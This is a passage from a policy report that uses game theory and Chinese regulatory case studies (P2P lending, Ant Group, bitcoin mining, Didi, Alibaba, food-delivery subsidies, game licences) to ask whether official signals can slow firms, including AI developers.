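The game assumes that firms are better off slowing together than racing together, which may be false. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a race in which two developers earn 2 each per round if both cut corners and only 1 each if both are careful. But cutting corners adds to the risk of losing everything at the end. Two developers that are always careful can expect 59 each over the whole race. Two that always cut corners can expect 68 each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, so being careful together is better only if the risk of disaster is above about 13%. If firms thought the risk was lower, a request to slow down would go against their shared interests, and reassuring them that the others would slow down too wouldn't help.

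People also disagree about which game AI developers are in. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. That is plausible, because a lab loses little by running the same safety tests as its rivals, but it is an assumption. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma for the race itself, arguing that people overestimate the benefits of racing and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two competing states and find that a race can become a stag hunt if both think that losing control of the technology would be bad enough.

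Eight large platforms and start-ups build China's leading models. If one firm racing would undo the benefit of the others' restraint, and the expected penalty is 1.5, each firm would need to think it more than 50% likely that all seven rivals would slow. If the rivals decide independently, that means being about 91% sure of each one. This is probably too pessimistic, because a public signal would affect all seven at once and one small defector might not matter much. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, find that when a whole industry faces the threat of a tax, some firms have an incentive to free-ride, but a subgroup still has reason to take part.

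Beijing's signals also don't bind foreign rivals. Suppose competition from American labs reduces what Chinese firms get by slowing together from 4 to 2.5. A firm that races while its Chinese rival slows still gets 3, as in the original stag hunt, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Beijing could then fail to slow Chinese firms even if it convinced each one that the others would slow. An American slowdown might not be enough to prevent this, since in one situation Roussel and colleagues describe, the leading state pauses for fear of a catastrophe while the one behind races to overtake it.

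When firms can hide what they do, penalties and signals both become weaker, because officials catch fewer violations and firms can't check on each other. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that developers can train models in secret, and that it may be unclear which capabilities are dangerous until someone has built them.

Firms also compete repeatedly, which makes restraint easier. Suppose each firm slows until the other races, then races in every later round. In the prisoner's dilemma with no penalty, a firm that keeps slowing gets 4 every round, while one that races gets 5 once and 2 in each round after that. Slowing is better if the firm values each round more than a third as much as the one before. A signal could then start the restraint without any threat from the state, and could also settle what form the restraint takes. McAdams and Nadler give the example of a fishing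 community that must agree on whether to limit licences, catches or fishing days. But a lab that expects its next model to give it a lasting lead has little reason to fear later retaliation by its rivals.

### Six conditions

The game and its limits suggest six conditions that make firms more likely to do what officials ask:

- The conduct is visible. Officials are then more likely to catch firms that disobey, and firms can see whether their rivals are complying.
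- The request is clear. Firms can't coordinate on slowing down if each has a different idea of what it means.
- A chokepoint exists, meaning something that a firm can't do without and the state can withhold, such as a licence or a stock listing. Officials can then threaten a loss larger than the profit from disobeying.
- Compliance is cheap. In the prisoner's dilemma, a firm gains 1 by racing while its rival slows, and the expected penalty has to exceed this before a signal can work. The less a firm gives up by complying, the smaller that penalty can be.
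- The firms are few, so each needs to be confident about only a handful of rivals.
- Other state priorities don't pull the other way. Otherwise firms may doubt that officials would punish them, or expect their rivals to follow the competing priority.

The Shanghai Stock Exchange's 2012 dividend rule met most of these conditions. The exchange asked profitable companies to pay out at least 30% of their annual profits or explain publicly why they hadn't. About 98% of eligible companies did one or the other, according to Bourveau, Gao and colleagues (2025) in *China's Successful Securities Regulation to Protect Investors*. The share paying at least 30% rose from 32% to 75% in the first year. The request was clear and easy to check, companies depended on the exchange for their listing, and those that wanted to keep their cash had an easy alternative. The exchange went beyond signalling by writing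 a rule and setting up teams to monitor the companies that chose to explain. The rule worked on a large number of companies, probably because a company that pays a dividend doesn't need to know whether its competitors are paying one too.

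## What did fintech firms do when regulators signalled?

Chinese regulators asked financial technology (fintech) firms to give up products, and sometimes whole businesses, that made a lot of money. The firms had no way out as easy as the one in the Shanghai exchange's dividend rule. Peer-to-peer lenders, the payments company Ant Group and bitcoin miners all received years of signals before officials resorted to force.

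### Peer-to-peer lending

Peer-to-peer (P2P) platforms are websites that match savers with people and small firms who want to borrow. They appeared in China in 2007, and for years officials left them almost unregulated. As late as November 2015, Xi spoke in favour of "inclusive finance", meaning financial services for people whom banks neglect. The Diplomat counts the speech as official approval of the industry. At the peak, about 5,000 platforms issued more than $150 billion of loans from 50 million investors, according to Caixin's *China's 4-Year Crackdown Leaves Just Three P2P Lenders Standing* (2020).

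Ezubao, one of the largest lending platforms, collapsed in December 2015 after taking about 50 billion yuan from some 900,000 people, mostly for borrowers it had invented. Xi then named Ezubao and another firm, Zhongjin, as frauds that had to stop. In August 2016, well before the industry's closure in 2020, regulators issued written rules that barred platforms from pooling savers' money or guaranteeing returns and told them to register with local authorities. But registration stalled, and thousands of platforms kept operating without it.

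In November 2020 Liu Fushou, a senior banking regulator, said that the number of borrowers and the total amount of loans had fallen for 28 months in a row. This means the steady decline began only in mid-2018, more than two years after the warnings.

Warnings alone couldn't stop the frauds, because a fraudulent platform couldn't comply and survive. One that paid existing savers with new savers' money would collapse as soon as it stopped taking deposits, and its owner would probably go to prison. By carrying on, he gained a few months to hide money or leave the country. He already knew that fraud was a crime, so he learned from a warning only that he might have less time. Honest platforms faced something closer to a prisoner's dilemma. Savers had come to expect guaranteed returns, and a platform that dropped its guarantee would lose them to one that didn't.

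Some owners did pay attention to the state, though not in the way officials wanted. *The failure of Chinese peer-to-peer lending platforms* (He and Li, 2020) found that owners of failing platforms were much less likely to run off with investors' money just before major political events, probably because they expected the police to be more alert then. The paper also found that large platforms, and those with listed companies as major shareholders, were less likely to go bankrupt or have their owners run off. These platforms had more to lose from a scandal, although they may also just have had more money.

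By the end of November 2019, 456 peer-to-peer lending platforms remained, according to China Daily's *Peer-to-peer lenders losing sheen in China* (2019). That month the government ordered the remaining platforms to become small-loan companies within two years, the South China Morning Post's *P2P* reports. Platforms with more than 5 billion yuan in longer-term loans could get up to two more years. China Banking News (2020) counts 29 platforms at the end of June 2020, 15 at the end of August, six in mid-October and three at the start of November. By mid-November there were none, a year before the general deadline.

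About nine-tenths of the platforms had already closed by the time of the 2019 order, so it can't explain most of the closures. HKUST IEMS's *Why did the peer-to-peer lending market fail in China* stresses that repeated frauds and collapses destroyed investors' confidence. Officials had also been running a national clean-up since 2016, so platforms were closing under pressure from both the police and their own customers.

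Savers lost money because of the delay. In August 2020 the head of the banking regulator said that platforms still owed investors more than 800 billion yuan. By February 2021 police had recovered a little over 80 billion yuan in assets, according to Caixin's *Chinese Police Snatch Back 80 Billion Yuan From Disgraced P2P Platforms* (2021). That is about a tenth of what investors were owed, although some borrowers may have repaid their loans later.

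### Ant Group

Ant runs the payment app Alipay and used it to sell loans, insurance and investments. Unlike the P2P lenders, it was a single, well-known company with a profitable legal business. Regulators had also given it plenty of hints. In 2018 the central bank chose Ant for trial supervision as a financial holding company, which would require it to hold more capital against its risks. That year insurance regulators also objected to Xianghubao, a scheme on Alipay whose members shared the cost of each other's serious illnesses. Ant's insurance partner withdrew, but Ant relabelled the scheme as mutual aid and kept it running.

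The largest problem was lending. By mid-2020 Ant had arranged about 2.1 trillion yuan of outstanding loans, but banks and other investors had put up around 98% of the money. They bore most of the losses if borrowers defaulted, while Ant collected fees. Regulators had worried about this for some time. Other internet companies had similar arrangements on a smaller scale.

In a speech in Shanghai on 24 October 2020, Ant's founder, Jack Ma, accused Chinese banks of thinking like pawnshops and regulators of stifling innovation. On 2 November four regulators summoned Ma and two other executives. The same day, officials published draft rules that would make online lenders put up at least 30% of the money for loans they made jointly with banks. If the rules had applied to all the loans Ant had arranged, it would have needed roughly another 600 billion yuan. On 3 November, two days before trading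 was due to start, the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended Ant's listing, which would have raised more than $34 billion.

The speech, the summons, the draft and the suspension all came within eleven days, so nobody can say how Ant would have responded to a summons or a draft rule alone. Its earlier record suggests that it would have negotiated. After the suspension it conceded almost everything. It agreed to become a financial holding company, moved its consumer lending into a newly licensed firm and closed Xianghubao in 2021. In February 2021 the banking regulator wrote the 30% minimum into binding rules for banks, so Ant could no longer wait for a milder draft.

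The fine came last, in July 2023, when regulators took 7.123 billion yuan ($984 million) from Ant and its affiliates, including confiscated income, and announced that they were moving from a clean-up to "normalised supervision" (Hong Kong Free Press, *China's Ant Group fined almost US$1 billion*, 2023). The violations ranged from consumer protection to anti-money-laundering checks. The penalty included an order to discontinue Xianghubao, which Ant had already closed (Shine, *Ant Group fined while financial regulators acknowledge progress in rectification*). Losing its listing was a far bigger threat to Ant than the fine, which was less than its profit in a single quarter, 9.6 billion yuan (Fortune, 2023). Ant could easily afford the fine and had made most of the changes before it knew the amount.

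Ant's rivals copied the cheap changes much faster than the expensive ones. In mid-December 2020 a central bank official publicly compared platforms that sold bank deposits without a financial licence to unlicensed drivers. Ant stopped offering deposits to new customers within days, and the finance businesses of Tencent, JD.com and Baidu soon did the same, all before a formal ban in January 2021. The companies gave up little by complying, and anyone with a phone could check whether they had complied.

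Fintech firms found it harder to restructure their lending. In April 2021 regulators summoned 13 firms, including Tencent, JD.com, Meituan and ByteDance, and gave them instructions much like those they had given Ant. Regulators did not say that platforms had fixed most of the main problems until July 2023. On the day they fined Ant, they also fined Tencent's payment business, Tenpay, 2.4 billion yuan, according to Insurance Journal's *China Ends Ant Group’s Regulatory Revamp With Fine of $984M* (2023). Ant's example may have persuaded its rivals that they had to change, but regulators still supervised them closely for more than two years while they did so.

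### Cryptocurrency and hidden mining

Cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin are digital money that no central bank issues. In December 2013 China's central bank and four other agencies told banks and payment companies not to handle bitcoin, though people could still trade it at their own risk. In September 2017 the central bank and six other regulators banned cryptocurrency trading and initial coin offerings, in which companies raise money by selling new digital tokens (Dechert, *China to Lead in Blockchain, Digital Currency*, 2019). Several large exchanges moved abroad and kept serving Chinese customers.

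In September 2021 regulators declared cryptocurrency business in mainland China illegal. Some Chinese firms got around the rules by issuing tokens through offshore companies they controlled, and in February 2026 eight agencies banned that too unless regulators approve it, according to Liao, Xia and colleagues (2026). These restrictions were binding, but firms still looked for activities that the wording didn't cover.

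By contrast, officials signalled against mining for several years without banning it. Miners earn new coins by running specialised computers that compete to solve puzzles, which uses a great deal of electricity. In January 2018 the government's internet-finance regulator asked local governments to "guide" miners to an "orderly exit", using electricity prices, land, tax and environmental policy. Local offices were to report progress every month, according to a leaked document described in Quartz's *China wants an orderly exit from bitcoin mining*.

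Local governments had reason not to push miners, since large mines paid a lot of tax and bought a lot of power. A staff member at Bitmain, which ran some of the world's largest mines, told Quartz that the company had heard nothing from the Xinjiang government. Smaller miners were hard to find, especially in the mountains of Sichuan and Yunnan, where some owners of private hydropower plants had started mining with their own electricity.

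China had more than two-thirds of the world's bitcoin mining at the time of the request. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) puts its share at 75.5% in September 2019, twenty months later. The two figures may not use the same method, but they give no sign that miners were leaving. In April 2019 the state planner, the NDRC, put mining on a draft list of industries to eliminate. It left mining off the final version in November without explaining why, so miners who had ignored the request had judged the government correctly.

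Cryptocurrency miners misjudged regulators in 2021. From about May, authorities shut down mines in Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia, Sichuan and other provinces. In September the NDRC barred power companies from supplying miners. Forkast reports that the NDRC later threatened to charge punitive electricity prices to organisations caught mining, and said it would focus on state-owned ones.

The best-known evidence on what happened next comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, at Cambridge University. Its researchers put China's share at 46% in April 2021 and at zero in July and August. In September it was suddenly 22.29%, and in January 2022 it was 21.11%, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). Since the whole network was growing, those shares imply that mining in China rose by roughly 30% over those four months, from about 30 to about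 40 exahashes per second. (An exahash is a billion billion guesses at the puzzle.)

The estimates depend on mining pools, groups of miners who combine their computing power and share the rewards. Each participating pool uses miners' internet addresses to locate them by country and sends the totals to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which assumes that the rest of the network has the same distribution. The centre's *Methodology* gives the sample as only 32% to 38% of the world's mining, from pools that mostly started in China, so Chinese miners may be overrepresented.

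A more serious problem is that miners can use a virtual private network or another relay to appear to be elsewhere. The Cambridge figures showed 3.06% of mining in Germany and 1.97% in Ireland, where the researchers knew of no significant mines. They also doubt that miners could have built so much hidden capacity in China in one month. They think it more likely that many never stopped mining, hid behind foreign relays in July and August, and switched back to Chinese relays as they grew less afraid, because a slow connection costs them money. The estimate of zero was therefore probably too low, and the September jump was partly a change in how miners disguised themselves.

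But the ban did close many Chinese mines, although it never removed all of them. Anyone can estimate the network's total computing power from how quickly miners solve the puzzles, and a relay can't disguise that total. It fell to 57 exahashes per second on 27 June 2021, less than a third of its level before the ban, although daily estimates are noisy. It took until December to recover, and much of the recovery happened in the United States.

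Bitcoin mining continued in China even after officials formally banned it in 2021. Reuters' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* reports that China had 14% of the world's mining in October 2025, when the price of bitcoin reached a record. Miners told Reuters they used power that Xinjiang couldn't send elsewhere, and a source at an equipment maker pointed to spare data centres left after local governments built too many. Canaan, which makes mining machines, earned 2.8% of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024. It said selling the machines there was legal. A February 2026 notice banned such sales and made provincial governments fully responsible for stopping mining, according to the translation in MEXC's *Multiple ministries issued a notice on further preventing and handling risks* (2026).

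Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, puts China's share at 12.2% in the third quarter of 2026 and attributes its decline over the past year to enforcement in Xinjiang. The estimate combines pool data with machine sales and use of mining software, so it isn't directly comparable with Cambridge's. China's share still amounts to 115 exahashes per second. If the machines use about 25 joules per trillion hashes, a rough figure for recent models, they need nearly 3 gigawatts, about the output of three large nuclear reactors.

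All that computing continued under a ban, in a country whose government controls the power grid. This suggests that a clear prohibition isn't enough to stop computing that people can hide. A government also has to find the machines, often relying on local officials and power suppliers who would rather sell the electricity. And it has to keep the expected penalty above profits, which can rise quickly, as they did when the bitcoin price went up. Bitcoin mines are unusually easy to hide because their owners can split them into small, separate sites, whereas the largest AI training runs need many thousands of chips working closely together. But the public can see a running total of the computing power used for bitcoin, and nothing similar exists for AI training.

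### How the cases fit the six conditions

The conditions from the two-firm game help to explain why Ant gave way more completely than the others.

| Condition | P2P lending | Ant and its rivals | Bitcoin mining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visible conduct | No, platforms could invent borrowers | Yes for products in an app, less so for risk controls | Large mines yes, small ones no |
| Clear request | Clear on fraud, unsettled on legal business until 2016 | Vague before November 2020, detailed afterwards | Contradictory until 2021 |
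| Chokepoint | Weak, since platforms ran without registering | Strong: stock listings and financial licences | Electricity, which local suppliers wanted to sell |
| Cheap compliance | No, and fatal for frauds | Cheap for deposits, costly for lending | No, miners had to close or move abroad |
| Few firms | About 5,000 | Ant and 13 others | Many, some of them unknown to officials |
| No competing priorities | No, leaders wanted inclusive finance | Not until late 2020 | No, because of local tax and power sales |

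Ant met several of these conditions long before it changed its behaviour. It was one large company, and it had always needed the state's permission for its listing and many of its products. Then, in November 2020, officials used their power over the listing, which showed that they now cared more about financial risk than about Ant's growth. A chokepoint seems to have little effect while firms believe officials won't use it.

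None of the three cases is a clean test of signalling alone, because enforcement eventually followed in each. But on three occasions firms had only officials' words to respond to, before any hard measure on the same matter. Fraudulent lenders ignored the warnings of 2015 and early 2016, and miners ignored the request of 2018. Only the platforms selling bank deposits obeyed, in December 2020. Ant's listing had been halted about six weeks earlier, so the same remark from the same official might have achieved much less a year before.

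## How did internet platforms respond to warnings?

After regulators halted Ant's listing in November 2020, other Chinese companies had good reason to check that officials approved before selling shares. The ride-hailing company Didi met with officials who had doubts, but it still listed in New York in June 2021.

### Didi's New York listing

According to The Edge Singapore, regulators including the CAC, the internet regulator, met with Didi before the listing and raised concerns that the disclosures expected of a company listed in America could put its data in foreign hands. Fortune (2021) reports that the CAC was also uneasy about sensitive information on Didi's maps and advised the company to wait until it had done a thorough internal security review.

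Didi says it never received an explicit warning. The CAC had never blocked a Chinese company's foreign listing and technically had no power to. A lawyer quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Didi Chuxing ‘forced its way’ to a New York listing* explains that most Chinese companies listed in America through an offshore holding company, so they didn't need direct approval from securities regulators. Venture capitalists who had put billions into Didi also wanted their money back. The company finished its sales pitch to new investors within days, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Chinese Regulators Suggested Didi Delay Its US IPO*. On 30 June 2021, the day before the Party's hundredth anniversary, Didi raised $4.4 billion.

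The CAC announced a cybersecurity review two days later, and two days after that it suspended downloads of Didi's app (Euronews, 2021). The review rules weren't an obvious fit, since they dealt mainly with the security of network products that organisations buy (DigiChina, *CAC Announces 'Cybersecurity Review' of Ride-Hailing Giant Didi, Just After Its IPO*, 2021). But the CAC didn't need power over listings to punish Didi for listing, because it could cut the company off from new customers.

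Didi's app stayed out of Chinese app stores for about 18 months. Existing users could still book rides, but the removal gave rivals time to win new users. Didi had sold its shares at $14, and they were worth less than $3 when they left the New York exchange in June 2022. In July the CAC fined the company 8.026 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) for breaking data laws. That was little more than a quarter of what Didi had raised in its listing, so a company that expected only a fine might still have gone ahead.

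It isn't clear whether Didi misunderstood the advice or ignored it. According to Lemert and Runde (2021), in *After Didi Fiasco, China Imposes Cybersecurity Reviews on Foreign IPOs*, regulators reportedly thought they had already stopped the listing. If so, an explicit "no" might have been enough. But the hurried timetable suggests that Didi's managers knew officials might object and hoped they would accept the listing once it had happened.

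Didi took the next request more seriously. In late 2021 the CAC reportedly asked it to leave the New York exchange, and in early December Didi announced that it would. It later told shareholders that it couldn't complete the review without delisting. Both requests were private and came from the same regulator, but by the time of the second, Didi's app had already been removed from the app stores.

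Other companies were more cautious. ByteDance had reportedly shelved its own plans for a foreign listing earlier in 2021, after officials raised data security concerns with the company. In the weeks after Didi's punishment, the medical-data company LinkDoc and the fitness app Keep reportedly dropped plans to list in New York, before any rule required them to. Officials soon moved to a formal rule. On 10 July 2021 the CAC published a draft that would require companies holding data on more than a million users to pass a cybersecurity review before listing abroad. The rule took effect in February 2022.

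### Alibaba's exclusivity demands

Alibaba had more warning than Didi. The market regulator, SAMR, later found that since 2015 the company had stopped merchants from opening shops or joining sales on rival sites, a practice that Chinese businesses call "choose one of two". Its rival JD.com complained to regulators in 2015. A law that took effect in 2019 barred platforms from placing unreasonable restrictions on merchants, and that November SAMR told more than 20 platforms, including Alibaba, that forced exclusivity was illegal. Alibaba continued the practice until SAMR investigated it at the end of 2020.

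In April 2021 China's market regulator, SAMR, fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, or 4% of its 2019 sales in China. The law allowed up to 10%. Three days later SAMR and two other agencies called in 34 platforms and gave them a month to find and correct their own violations. By the end of that week SAMR had published pledges from all of them. Nobody can audit a large company in three days, so the pledges show only that the platforms were quick to promise compliance.

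Meituan, China's largest food-delivery company, was one of the 34 companies. SAMR opened an investigation into Meituan less than two weeks after the meeting, and in October fined it 3.44 billion yuan for exclusivity demands going back to 2018. The pledge evidently didn't protect Meituan from punishment for earlier conduct, but the fine doesn't show whether Meituan kept the pledge.

Alibaba probably stopped, at least openly. In August 2024, after three years of supervision, SAMR announced that the company had ended the practice. SAMR was judging the results of its own supervision, but merchants and rivals would have had good reason to object if it was wrong.

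Exclusivity lasted longer elsewhere. Hotels accused Trip.com, China's largest online travel agency, of forcing exclusive deals on them. By August 2026, during an antitrust case, Trip.com had dropped its exclusive deals with high-end hotels, according to a Goldman Sachs analysis cited by 高 in *竞争格局缓和”下的美团*. In September, SAMR fined it 5.2 billion yuan over its hotel-booking monopoly, *China investigates Meituan and Alibaba units for suspected antitrust violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports. In food delivery, draft rules from June 2026 would forbid platforms to stop merchants from working with competitors, according to 东方财富网's *烧掉1000亿元却没有赢家 外卖补贴大战迎来监管终局* (2026), so the problem had presumably not disappeared.

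The 2021 fine seems to have changed Alibaba's behaviour more than that of other platforms. Platforms that had only made promises knew that SAMR had ignored Alibaba's conduct for five years, and may have expected it to take just as long to act against them.

### Donations for "common prosperity"

Platforms responded much faster when officials asked for generosity. In August 2021 a meeting chaired by Xi promoted "common prosperity", a Party slogan about narrowing the gap between rich and poor, and encouraged high earners and businesses to give more back to society. Nobody published a target or said which companies should pay.

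Within about a day, Tencent promised 50 billion yuan, on top of the 50 billion it had set aside for social projects in April. Two weeks later, Alibaba promised 100 billion yuan by 2025. Each company would spend the money over several years and decide for itself what to fund and when. Alibaba's plan included a 20 billion yuan development fund for its home province of Zhejiang, but it also covered investment in technology and support for small businesses, which an e-commerce company might want to pay for anyway.

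Alibaba's promise came to about 25 billion yuan a year over four years, or roughly 3.5% of its annual revenue at the time. If all of that had been additional spending, the yearly cost would have exceeded its antitrust fine. But a company can count existing projects towards such a promise, and its accounts can't show what it would have spent without the slogan. The announcements are therefore good evidence that a vague signal can produce a fast public response from companies that feel threatened, but poor evidence that it moved much money.

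Vague wording can make even binding rules hard to enforce. In March 2022 the CAC's regulation on recommendation algorithms required platforms to "actively transmit positive energy". Singer and Sheehan judge that many of its provisions, including this one, were too vague to enforce. But the regulation pushed platforms to let users turn off algorithmic recommendations, a specific requirement that anyone could check by opening an app.

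### The crackdown eases

Alibaba's New York shares fell by about 80% between late October 2020 and late October 2022, and estimates of the total fall in the value of Chinese technology companies during the crackdown run to more than $1 trillion. The crackdown caused only part of these losses, because Covid lockdowns, a property slump, rising American interest rates and a threat to remove Chinese companies from American exchanges also hit share prices. The damage to the for-profit tutoring industry was easier to attribute to the crackdown. Singer and Sheehan note that the government showed little hesitation in wrecking the industry, which had been worth tens of billions of dollars.

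Leaders started to signal relief in March 2022, when a committee chaired by Vice-Premier Liu He called for the regulatory work on large platforms to finish as soon as possible. Hong Kong's main index of technology shares rose 22% that day. The committee had only issued a statement after a meeting, but investors seemed confident that it could follow through.

Regulators fined Didi four months after the statement, so the easing was gradual. Singer and Sheehan date the larger change to late 2022 and attribute it to two shocks. Economic growth fell to 3.1% that year, and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November convinced Chinese leaders that their own developers had fallen behind. The leaders were then ready to give up some control to help companies catch up. Didi's app returned to the app stores in January 2023.

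A platform that had survived until then could conclude that regulators were able to do enormous damage, as Zhang's account of the regulatory cycle would predict, but that they stopped when the economy weakened or when China seemed to be losing a technology race. In 2025, the food-delivery companies tested how much the threat of such damage still mattered.

### The food-delivery war

JD.com entered food delivery in February 2025, competing with Meituan and Alibaba's Ele.me. It offered large discounts and waived commissions for some restaurants. On 13 May, SAMR and four other authorities summoned the three companies and told them to correct unfair practices, according to *Chinese regulators summon food delivery firms over unfair practices* (Cheng, 2025).

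Seven weeks later, on 2 July, Alibaba's Taobao shopping app launched a 50 billion yuan subsidy campaign with weekly coupons worth 188 yuan, and Meituan set out to match it, according to TechNode (2025). SAMR summoned the companies again on 18 July. On 1 August they published pledges to plan subsidies better, avoid irrational promotions and stop selling far below cost, according to *Platforms to rein in aggressive discounting* (Cheng, 2025). MLex's *Amid bitter price wars, China's food-delivery giants commit to fairer competition* (2025) describes the announcements as coordinated.

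The companies already had plenty of reason to stop the price war. In the second quarter JD.com's profit fell by half and Meituan's by nearly 97%, according to Caixin (2025). 虎嗅网's *有红包才下单的人，美团想放弃你们了* (2026) recounts that Meituan's chief executive, Wang Xing, recalled imagining, when the company first sold shares, that it would handle 100 million orders a day by 2025 and earn one yuan on each. Meituan handled up to 150 million orders a day that summer, but the price war kept it from earning that profit.

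The table compares the signals with the operating profit of Meituan's core local business, which includes food delivery, restaurant deals and hotel booking. Most of the profit figures come from 虎嗅网. The figure for the second quarter of 2025 is calculated from the growth rate 高 gives, and the latest is from 凤凰网财经's *美团Q3营收1156亿超预期，调整后净利18.5亿扭亏但略逊预期* (2026).

| Quarter | Signals and other events | Core profit (billion yuan) |
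| --- | --- | --- |
| Jan–Mar 2025 | JD.com enters the market | 13.5 |
| Apr–Jun 2025 | First summons | 3.7 |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | Alibaba's campaign, second summons, pledges | −14.1 |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | First full quarter after the pledges | −10.0 |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | Antitrust inquiry opens | −2.0 |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | Food-safety fines, draft subsidy rules | 5.7 |
| Jul–Sep 2026 | Consultation on the draft rules ends | 5.7 |

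The summonses and pledges didn't end the subsidy war. Meituan's worst quarter included the second summons and the pledges, and the company still lost 10 billion yuan in the next quarter. The three companies spent an extra 156.8 billion yuan on marketing in the last nine months of 2025, according to *外卖平台，不得如此“补贴”！* (2026) by 央视新闻, the state broadcaster's news service. It puts their lost profit for the year at about 173 billion yuan, more than nine times Alibaba's antitrust fine.

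On 9 January 2026 the State Council's antitrust committee opened an inquiry into the whole food delivery sector. Cheng (2026), in *China launches antitrust review of food delivery sector*, describes it as an investigation and assessment of competition under the antitrust law. The committee accused no particular company of an offence, but the inquiry went beyond signalling because officials were now gathering evidence they could use later.

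SAMR also continued to signal, reposting a newspaper commentary titled "The Food Delivery Battle Should End" on 26 March. Meituan's shares rose almost 14% that day, and Alibaba's and JD.com's by nearly 5% each, according to GMT Eight's *Food Delivery War Nears Its End?* (2026). Investors evidently expected all three companies to gain from a truce. By contrast, Alibaba's shares had fallen 13% when SAMR announced its investigation of the company in 2020.

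In April SAMR fined seven platforms, including Meituan, JD.com and Alibaba's delivery services, a combined 3.6 billion yuan for hosting food sellers with false or missing licences (Ellichipuram, 2026, *China fines e‑commerce platforms for food delivery violations*). The fines were unrelated to subsidies and tiny compared with what the companies were spending to win customers.

On 17 June SAMR published ten draft rules on subsidies. According to *我国将规范外卖平台补贴行为 征求意见稿出台* (戴, 2026), platforms would not be allowed to use large, long-running subsidies to shut out competitors, force merchants to take part or make them bear the cost. Platforms would also have to publish information about each campaign before and after it. As an example of what the rules were meant to stop, the state broadcaster described a restaurant that was drawn into a promotion and received 1.25 yuan for dumplings priced at 18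 yuan.

All three companies declared their firm support the same day, in very similar words (澎湃新闻, *国家规范外卖平台补贴行为，美团、淘宝闪购、京东外卖：坚决拥护*, 2026). But they continued their rivalry in other ways. According to Feng's *Dishing the dirt* (2026), official media alleged that month that Meituan had paid merchants to report irregularities at a competitor. Meituan faced similar complaints itself.

### Why subsidies eventually fell

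Subsidies fell in 2026. Meituan spent 27 billion yuan on marketing between July and September, down from 33.8 billion a year earlier, and JD.com and Alibaba were also losing less on delivery, according to *美团想起来自己是开公司的了* (王, 2026). Wang Xing said the industry had reached a turning point, with bigger orders and fewer very cheap ones. But in August Meituan's managers had said the industry's subsidies were still high compared with 2024 and a full return to normal would take several more quarters.

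The inquiry probably helped, since Meituan's losses shrank by 8 billion yuan in the quarter when it opened, twice as much as in the quarter before. But the losses were already shrinking, and the companies had another reason to stop, as their huge spending wasn't changing the ranking. At the peak of the subsidy war Meituan still had more than half of all orders, according to 每经网's *补贴泡沫出清后增长超预期 美团三季报验证高质量修复成色* (2026). The inquiry, the commentary, the draft rules and a year of losses all gave the companies reason to stop, so it's impossible to say how much each contributed.

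The signals of 2025 failed because the companies, unlike the firms in the two-firm game, weren't in the same position. The case otherwise looked promising for signalling, since there were only three main companies, anyone with a phone could see their coupons, and all three would have saved money by stopping together. A truce suited Meituan because it would have protected its market lead, but JD.com and Alibaba were trying to take its customers. The same request can therefore affect companies unequally, and those that are behind have the most reason to resist it.

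The request was also vague. Officials asked for "rational" competition without saying how large a subsidy could be, so each company could present its own discounts as reasonable and a rival's as the problem. Beijing also wanted people to spend more, and discounted meals encouraged that. Each summons that brought no penalty made the next one less frightening. In August 2026 officials in Hunan province summoned the same three companies over food safety and the treatment of delivery riders, and the companies' regional managers promised improvements.

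In late November 王 said regulators were still planning the limits on large subsidies. SAMR has moved faster in hotel booking. On 19 September its Beijing branch announced investigations of four travel platforms, including units of Meituan and Alibaba, after SAMR and the culture ministry met with the industry.

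## Did limits on video games change what firms and players did?

Food-delivery companies could launch a new round of coupons without asking anyone. A Chinese publisher can't launch a game that way, because every title needs a licence from the games regulator, the NPPA, before it goes on sale. Publishers need a steady supply of new games, so they keep returning to the same regulator, which can hurt them simply by not answering. (The registration of public AI services is a comparable licence.)

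### When the licences stopped

The Party's propaganda department has controlled game regulation since 2018, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese video gaming official steps down after market rout*. In April 2021 officials began scoring games out of five for originality, values and cultural content, and rejecting any that scored two or less, Sixth Tone reports.

In 2018 approvals stopped for about nine months while the government reorganised the agencies in charge. Publishers found the next freeze harder to interpret, and the NPPA published no conditions for ending it. The NPPA released a list of approved games in July 2021 and did not publish another until 11 April 2022, when it unexpectedly licensed 45. RADII's *Industry Insider Recounts Impact of China's Now-lifted Video Game Freeze* counts 1,308 approvals in 2020 and 679 in 2021.

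Small companies had the least money to get through the freeze on new game licences. The South China Morning Post's *China gaming crackdown* says the freeze caused about 14,000 small studios and gaming-related firms to close. But PocketGamer.biz cites an estimate that 18,000 closed in 2020, when licences were plentiful. KrASIA's *China's refusal to approve new games forces gaming companies to cut staff* dates the 14,000 closures to the second half of 2021, which would be a faster rate than in 2020. China Briefing's *China Resumes License Approval* spreads them over the whole of 2021, which would be a slower rate. The freeze surely put some studios out of business, but these figures can't show how many.

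Larger publishers could sell abroad. Tencent, the biggest, tried to expand overseas while its domestic games revenue fell every quarter, from 33.6 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2021 to 31.2 billion a year later (TechNode, 2022). TechNode attributes the fall mainly to new limits on children's playing time. But children brought in only 4.8% of Tencent's domestic game receipts in September 2020, so the shortage of new games probably contributed too.

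Foreign studios fared worse. The NPPA approved 97 imported games in 2020 and 76 in 2021 before the freeze, but none when it resumed approvals in April 2022. Nexon, South Korea's largest game company, postponed a Chinese release, and other studios gave up on the country.

The freeze seems to have changed how the surviving publishers did business. In a Reuters article that Loosley (2022) reposted to a mailing list, industry sources and analysts said approvals resumed after Tencent and others had made major changes to their business practices. They also pointed to the economic damage from the freeze, so officials may also have had economic reasons to end it. Tencent still had to wait until November 2022 for its first major licence in 18 months, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2022).

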